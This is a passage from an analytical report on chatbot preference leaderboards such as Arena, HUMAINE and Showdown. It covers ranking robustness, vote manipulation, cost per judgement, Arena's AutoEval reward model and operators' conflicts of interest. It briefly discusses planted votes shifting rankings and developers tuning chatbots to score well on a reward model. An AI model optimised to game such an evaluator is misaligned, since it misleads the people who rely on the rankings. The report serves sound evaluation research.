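| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that expert judges explain little of why MT-bench is more robust than Chatbot Arena, though the researchers think both the judges and the carefully designed questions contribute. When an AI judge replaced the experts, changing MT-bench's leader still required removing 1.7% of the verdicts, about 480 times the share needed to change Chatbot Arena's.

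The questions could still matter, since both sets of MT-bench verdicts use them. But both sets also cover the same six models, with GPT-4 first and Claude-v1 second. On Chatbot Arena, the top two were versions of the same model released a few months apart. Huang and colleagues had to remove two votes to change the leader there, but 38 when they left out every contest involving the runner-up, and 63 when they left out the second- to fifth-placed models.

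The number of models also affects the percentages. If six models appear equally often, each takes part in a third of all votes. With 45 models, each takes part in about 4%, and Chatbot Arena had at least that many. Most votes on a large leaderboard therefore involve neither of its top two models, but they still count towards the total, so the removed votes make up a smaller share of it.

The sports results support these explanations because they involve no raters or questions. The tennis data on ten players is almost as robust as MT-bench, while the basketball data on 50 teams is nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena.

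Experts or better questions may still help. To measure either benefit, researchers would have to keep the models the same, have experts judge answers to Chatbot Arena's prompts, and have ordinary visitors judge answers to MT-bench's questions.

The two-vote result is also less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking. When they removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes (about 575) at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

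Under Arena's rule that closely matched models can share a rank, 29 votes had to be removed to change which models were first. It is reasonable to conclude that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied and that readers should have ignored which one scored higher. Anyone could run the same test on HUMAINE, whose votes are published, but only Scale could run it on Showdown.

### Organised, careless and dishonest votes

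On an open site, a group can try to push a model up the ranking by voting for it repeatedly. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Another study found that an attacker could often recognise which model had written an anonymous answer. It recommended defences including logins, limits on how often people can vote, and automatic checks for malicious voting.

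Careless votes distort rankings less than votes cast to favour one model. If 4% of voters in an even contest choose at random, the result stays close to 50%. If the same 4% all vote for A, A gets 52%. Huang and colleagues cite Zhao, Rush and Goyal, who found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two models by up to five ranks. Random votes shrink all the gaps between models by about the same proportion, so those two models probably had scores close to their neighbours'.

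Paid panels attract people who want the money for as little effort as possible, and the measured rate of bad work depends heavily on how it is checked. Prolific removed less than 1.6% of HUMAINE's sample for low effort. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which also recruited through Prolific, discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements (15.5%) for failed attention checks, abnormal behaviour or incomplete pairs of answers, though the incomplete pairs may not have been the rater's fault.

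HUMAINE's live check covers only the conversation, so someone could chat normally for three turns and then answer the five questions at random without receiving a warning. Repeating a few comparisons would catch some of these people and also measure how often participants agree with their own earlier answers.

Volunteers can behave the same way if offered rewards. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes an arena that collected 12,890 preferences on models writing in Basque. Its users had to register and state their education and language skills. Rewards increased participation but attracted dishonest users who cared more about the quantity of their votes than the quality. Registration did not prevent this, because the rewards gave even users who registered honestly a reason to rush.

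Paid raters may also let a chatbot write their messages or choose the winner. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found that this is uncommon in online studies, but HUMAINE's live check would probably miss it, because a chatbot's messages are usually fluent and relevant. A chatbot's votes would be poor substitutes for human ones, since in PRISM-X, GPT-4o picked the same favourite out of four models as the person it was imitating only 32–40% of the time. Showdown's voters have less reason to cheat this way, because Scale doesn't pay them for votes.

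Scale AI limits each person to one verified account on Showdown. This doesn't show whether the person read both answers, and it doesn't stop a model's fans from voting for it under their own names.

Verified accounts also let analysts tell which votes came from the same person. Compar:IA's public data has no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not test whether repeat voters had made their margins of error too narrow. They resampled the votes by calendar week instead, and their main results hardly changed. But resampling by week tests for changes over time, and a single user could still have voted many times in the same week.

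### The same models on different sites

If leaderboards with very different raters produced the same order, the choice of raters would matter less. The top ranks of HUMAINE and Showdown are hard to compare because only one of HUMAINE's top five models in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among Showdown's 13 models at launch. The table shows positions for three models at roughly matching dates.

| Model | Leaderboard | Date | Position |
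|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena | May 2025 | 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HUMAINE | 2025 | 1st of 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Showdown | September 2025 | 1st of 13, or 4th with style control |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | Showdown | May 2026 | Tied for 1st |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | HUMAINE | July 2026 | 11th of 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HUMAINE | June 2026 | In the top three of 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compar:IA | July 2026 | 15th of 112, or 27th with style control |

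All three main leaderboards put Gemini 2.5 Pro first at some point in 2025, although Showdown did so only before style control. Their 2026 rankings differ much more. GPT-5.2 Chat's positions differ partly because Showdown lets models share first place and HUMAINE had more models that could finish ahead of it.

Three models are too few for a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Even ten shared models give a weak test. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares human ratings of ten models with benchmark results, notes that with so few models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

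Zilinskas and colleagues matched 49 models on Compar:IA and Arena in July 2026 and found a rank correlation of 0.79. Both sites let anyone vote, so this is agreement between two self-selected groups, and Compar:IA's is mostly French-speaking. Restricting Arena to its French prompts didn't bring the rankings closer (the correlation was 0.78 across 40 shared models), so language doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sites disagree.

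Showdown's rankings of its 13 launch models with and without style control also correlate at 0.79, although they use the same votes, prompts and raters and differ only in the formula. Since a statistical adjustment alone can produce a correlation of 0.79, the same figure between two sites is weak evidence that their voters want different things. A list of 13 models is not strictly comparable with a list of 49, however, because closely matched models change places easily.

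Chance also lowers the correlation. A leaderboard could measure this effect by splitting its raters randomly into two halves, ranking the models separately in each half and correlating the results. If Arena's two halves correlated at only 0.85, its correlation of 0.79 with Compar:IA would be close to the highest we could expect, whereas if they correlated at 0.99, the gap would reflect a real difference between the two sites' rankings. None of these leaderboards appears to publish such a figure.

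### Raters, prompts, settings or style?

Style control has the best-documented effect on rankings, because analysts can apply it to votes they already have. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted Compar:IA's scores for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The site's live leaderboard has its own adjustment for length and formatting, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

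Adjusting the ranking for formatting does not necessarily improve it. Zilinskas, who works for Compar:IA, and his colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on arena votes, such as science questions and programming tasks. The adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven, but slightly raised the correlation with Arena in all four versions of the comparison with Arena. None of these changes was statistically clear, and the researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

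They also found that formatting mattered less in longer conversations. Once they had accounted for the other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 16% higher odds of winning after a single turn, but only 3% higher odds after several. Users chose whether to continue, so people who had longer conversations may have differed in other ways. If the extra turns caused the drop, style control should alter HUMAINE's ranking less than Arena's, because HUMAINE requires at least three turns.

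Other comparisons hold different parts of the process constant. Most come from studies described earlier.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style control | The votes | 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places on Compar:IA |
| Amount of reasoning | The leaderboard and its pool of users | GPT-5 ranked 14th on Showdown at the low setting and 21st at the high one |
| Prompts | Both models and the AI judge | GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b in 97% of comparisons on Python games and 53% on film recommendations |
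| Raters, with more time and a search engine | The answers | GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13b in 81% of visitors' votes, and in 87% and 89% of two students' verdicts |

The results show that prompts, settings and style can each change a ranking considerably, even with no change in who votes. They don't show which factor matters most, because they come from different measures and models.

Settings such as the length limit can also affect rankings. In 8.6% of one model's answers on *RSI Arena*, the hidden reasoning used up this limit, and the site had to prompt the model again for a final answer. The same model might do better on a site with a higher limit, even with the same raters and prompts.

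No published study seems to have compared an open arena's visitors with a recruited panel on the same chatbot answers while keeping everything else the same. The founders' check of Arena's votes comes closest, but its raters also worked at a different time and with different tools. Arena's public votes can't provide this comparison, because the release of 136,000 votes contains no demographic information. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* had to divide voters by the language of their prompts, so its Polish and Chinese voters, for example, differ in what they asked as well as in who they are.

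Researchers could run the missing experiment by collecting prompts from people outside both groups and generating each model's answers once. Arena visitors and a stratified Prolific sample would judge the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions and time limit and no search engine. With about 770 votes from each group on a single pair of models, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of five points. If the analysis combined evidence across pairs, ten models would require about 6,900 comparisons from each group, less than a third of the number in HUMAINE's first paper.

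## What does a judgement cost, and who pays for it?

If each of those 6,900 comparisons took as long as one on HUMAINE, pay for the Prolific half of the experiment would be about £15,500. Pay is the easiest cost to estimate because studies that recruit through Prolific usually publish their hourly rates and session lengths. The cost of running a leaderboard on unpaid votes is harder to find.

### What Prolific's raters earn

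Petrova and colleagues paid HUMAINE's participants £9 an hour, and the median session took 15 minutes. That comes to £2.25 per comparison and about £54,000 for all 23,978 comparisons. Each one covers five questions, so one answer costs 45p.

For the original PRISM study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports the same hourly rate and an average session of 70 minutes. That is about £10.50 per person, and £15,750 in total if all 1,500 people finished. The total was probably lower, because a full session had six conversations, so 1,500 people would have produced 9,000, and the dataset has 8,011. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or £10.40 per person.

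Prolific adds a fee to what the raters earn. Its *What is your pricing?* lists the fee as 42.857% for companies and a third for universities and non-profits. The last column of the table applies the company rate to HUMAINE and the university rate to the other two studies, although the fee may have been different when the studies ran.

| Study | Time and hourly rate | Pay per session | Total pay | Total with current fee |
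|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 70 minutes at £9 | £10.50 | At most £15,750 | At most £21,000 |
| PRISM-X | 52 minutes at £12 | £10.40 | About £5,500 | About £7,300 |
| HUMAINE | 15 minutes at £9 | £2.25 | About £54,000 | About £77,000 |

Prolific doesn't need to charge itself a fee, so another company would pay £77,000 to copy HUMAINE. The totals leave out the costs of staff, software and running the models. Staff may be the largest of these, since £54,000 is roughly one researcher's salary for a year.

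The models probably cost much less than the raters. A typical HUMAINE conversation has six turns and therefore 12 answers. If each answer has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the answers cost six cents, compared with $3 for the rater's pay (Prolific treats £9 and $12 as equivalent hourly rates). Models that reason at length could cost ten times as much and still cost less than the rater.

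Live discussion is far more expensive. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), people recruited through Prolific did a task in groups of four. They earned about £10 each, with bonuses, for 35 minutes, including the wait for a group to form. One group cost about £40, enough for nearly 18 separate comparisons at HUMAINE's rate. A leaderboard could reduce the cost per comparison by giving each group several to discuss, because it would pay for the wait only once.

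### Free votes still cost money

Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it does pay for inference, which means running the models they judge. Inference was the main use of the company's first $100 million, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos.

Arena does not appear to have published its inference bill, but the token price above allows a rough estimate. If two models each write 500 tokens per turn, over the early average of 1.3 turns, a conversation would cost 1.3 cents. At about 8.5 conversations per vote, each vote would cost 11 cents. This estimate is probably too low, because it implies that all 700 million conversations cost only about $9 million. Longer conversations, hidden reasoning, images and video would all raise it.

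Arena also has to moderate what people type. Chiang and colleagues reported that moderation flagged 3% of requests in the site's first months. Arena has to protect users' privacy too, so it removes personal information from conversations before sharing them.

Scale pays for the free chat application behind Showdown. By March 2026, users had sent 29 million prompts, but that month's ranking used at most 334,000 comparisons, or one for every 87 prompts. If each answer cost half a cent, a comparison would cost at least 43 cents, and 87 cents if the ranking used only 167,000 comparisons, the low end of the possible range. Scale also has other reasons to offer the application, such as attracting and keeping workers, so only part of this cost is for the leaderboard.

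Both sites probably still pay less per vote than HUMAINE, although a HUMAINE comparison covers a longer conversation and more questions. But free access is hard to sustain without paying customers. Yupp, another site where people compared models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

### What would experts cost?

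Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, charges $60–200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade models' work. The experts receive less. The table applies Mercor's prices to the grading times in two expert studies, which may have paid quite different rates or nothing at all.

| Task | Time per comparison | Price to the customer |
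|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE, including Prolific's company fee | 15 minutes | $4.29 |
| MedArena, at Mercor's prices | 2.5 minutes on average | $2.50–8.30 |
| GDPval, at Mercor's prices | More than an hour | At least $60–200 |

A quick expert verdict can therefore cost about as much as a long conversation with a member of the public. The MedArena figure covers only the minutes experts spend on a comparison. It excludes the cost of finding them, checking their qualifications and providing any training.

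A judgement costs much more when the work takes longer to read. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model would cost at least $119,000 at Mercor's lowest price and $396,000 at its highest. At the same prices, all 1,571 of MedArena's votes would cost $3,900–13,100.

### Keeping a ranking current

Every new model needs new judgements. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. Arena can usually collect these without recruiting anyone, because new models attract visitors.

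Prolific needs about 1,100 comparisons to place a model in a tier, which costs £2,475 in pay. At that rate, the 26 models that HUMAINE added between the paper and July 2026 would have cost about £64,000, more than the paper's entire dataset did. If a new model would win 52% of votes against a close rival, it would take about 4,900 direct comparisons, or £11,000, to detect the lead from those alone.

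A developer that released three models in a quarter would pay at least $357,000 to have them judged on GDPval at Mercor's lowest price. Expert rankings that depend on long assignments are therefore likely to cover few models or to fall behind new releases.

### Adding another group

Prolific charges nothing extra for representative samples or for its existing screening questions. A comparison by a Hispanic Democrat costs the same £2.25 as anyone else's, if enough Hispanic Democrats are on the panel. Adding a new group about the size of HUMAINE's existing ones (1,848–2,636 comparisons) would cost £4,200–5,900.

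That would give a ranking with a margin of error of 10 to 12 percentage points. To match the 3.3-point margin of the overall ranking, the group would need about 24,000 comparisons of its own, which would cost £54,000. Doing this for all 22 groups would cost less than 22 times as much, because the groups overlap. At best, every comparison would count towards three groups, and the total would be about 176,000 comparisons, or £396,000. The actual total would be higher, because the groups aren't equally common.

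A site open to anyone has to collect many extra comparisons to get enough from a small group. People aged 55 or over are 7.4% of Showdown's users, so Scale would need about 13,500 comparisons to get 1,000 from them, assuming they vote as often as everyone else. Generating the models' answers would cost $5,900–11,700 by the estimate above, compared with $3,000 in pay for 1,000 older raters on Prolific. The other 12,500 votes would still improve the rankings for younger users, but recruiting is probably the cheaper way to reach a small group.

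Experts' availability may limit their use as much as their price does. If enough neurologists had the time, 1,848 comparisons would cost $4,600–15,400 at MedArena's speed.

### AutoEval and the cost of human votes

On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, a cheaper substitute that gives a new model a provisional score before people have voted on it. AutoEval uses a *reward model*, an AI model trained on millions of past votes to give any answer a single score.

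To rank a new chatbot, Arena has it answer real prompts that other chatbots have already answered on the live site. The reward model scores the new answer and an existing one, then converts the difference into a fraction of a vote using the Bradley-Terry formula for win rates. An answer that scores 0.5 higher than the other gets 62% of the vote. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on other models to calculate the new chatbot's score. This takes less than an hour, and Arena updates the result once enough people have voted.

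Arena tested the method with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026. For models released after that date, the correlation between AutoEval's ranking and the human ranking was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded ten points, and every time when it exceeded 15. A ten-point gap means the better model wins only 51.4% of the time. Detecting that gap directly would take roughly 9,400 votes and cost £21,000 at HUMAINE's rate.

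This is good evidence that AutoEval can predict how Arena's voters will rank models released in the next few months, because the test models were new. But even with a correlation of 0.98, the typical error could be about 2.3 places if Arena compared 40 models and used Spearman's rank correlation, the most common kind. Very high correlations are also easier to get when some models are much better than others. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), which has AI models judge pairs of answers, reports a correlation with human judgements of up to 97% across 66 models.

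The test also doesn't show how a different group of people would vote. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the reader, so its score is the same for a retired teacher and a young programmer. It learned to score answers from Arena's voters, and about a quarter of Arena's users write software for a living, according to Latent Space. The simulated raters in PRISM-X also reproduced the overall ranking almost perfectly but often failed to predict an individual's favourite.

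Arena could test AutoEval on other groups fairly cheaply. For example, it could pay 1,000 people over 55 to compare answers that AutoEval has already judged, which would cost at most £2,250 if each comparison took no longer than on HUMAINE. If AutoEval predicted their votes as well as it predicts those of Arena's usual voters, there would be less reason to pay for large samples of older people. If it did worse, the same votes could help train a separate reward model for that group.

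The reward model might also misjudge a chatbot with an unfamiliar style, giving it a high score when people would find it annoying, or a low score when they would like it. Arena acknowledges that voters' tastes change and that differences between leading models are becoming subtler, so it has to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes. The test covered three months at most.

Developers might also learn to tune their chatbots to score well on the reward model. Arena made a similar point about the AI judge that Singh and colleagues used. AutoEval has better evidence than that judge did, but the evidence comes from models whose developers had no AutoEval score to aim for. Continued human voting is the main protection against this, so AutoEval can reduce the number of votes Arena needs but can't safely replace them all.

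### What the operators sell

Prolific's fee is a percentage of raters' pay, so it earns more when its customers recruit more people. A company that copied HUMAINE would pay Prolific about £23,000 in fees. In *Get expert human feedback, fast*, Prolific also offers complete datasets, priced by project. The HUMAINE paper's conclusion that one overall leaderboard is not enough suits this business. Prolific's later scepticism about demographics is somewhat more believable because it does not suit the business.

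Scale and Surge sell data work to AI developers, and a leaderboard advertises the quality of their workers. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* makes this point about Surge and Mercor, whose public benchmarks help sell data and evaluations. Scale has an additional conflict of interest because of its deal with Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick is the baseline for Showdown's scores.

Academic studies have commercial connections too. Bertie Vidgen, one of the PRISM-X researchers, works at both Mercor and Oxford. The original PRISM team included people from Cohere and Meta, although Oxford researchers led the data collection and analysis.

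Arena sells the results of its own voting. It launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, and charges customers by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. In June 2026, its annualized revenue was more than a dollar for each of the 82 million votes ever cast on the site. According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale.

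This gives Arena a reason to use its visitors for private tests. Its policy reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of publicly available models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Arena gives the developer the test results privately, along with conversation data to help improve the model. A visitor who votes in such a battle tests the product without pay, but gets free answers and an early look at the model.

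Arena says that developers can't pay to be added to or removed from the public leaderboard, and that it evaluates all models by the same method. Sacra argues that Arena has to remain neutral, because users and customers would lose interest in a ranking they suspected of favouritism. That incentive only discourages favouritism that outsiders could detect.

### Who can check the results?

| Project | Votes | Method | Outside scrutiny |
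|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM and PRISM-X | Published, with raters' profiles | Papers | Other researchers have reanalysed PRISM's data |
| HUMAINE | Published, with demographic groups | Paper and open code | Peer review at ICLR |
| Arena | Partly published | Papers, open ranking code and a public log of changes | The study by Singh and colleagues |
| Showdown | Not published | Technical report | None apparent |

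HUMAINE has the strongest safeguards of the three commercial leaderboards, because outsiders can refit its ranking. Scale AI explains its formula in detail, but readers have to trust the votes that go into it.

Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard with the data it has released. That data includes only a fraction of the votes, so an outsider can check that the code works but can't reproduce the current scores. Customers of AI Evaluations, Arena's paid service, get representative samples of the feedback, so they can check their own results.

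The most thorough outside study of Arena, by Singh and colleagues, built its largest dataset, of 1.8 million battles, partly from private data that Arena had given to model developers such as Cohere. A university with no model on the site could not have obtained the same data. The dispute over how much data went to open models would also have been easier to settle if both sides had worked from a complete public record.

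In February 2026, Arena announced a programme that funds independent research on AI evaluation. The funding may lead to better methods, but researchers who depend on it are not ideal auditors of Arena.

None of these companies appears to have published an audit by an outside firm with access to all its records. An auditor of Arena would need the full vote log, the list of private tests, the rules for choosing pairs and the names of paying customers. The auditor could then check whether customers' models appeared more often, were paired with weaker opponents or had more unfavourable votes discarded than other companies' models. The audit would not require Arena to publish anyone's conversations.
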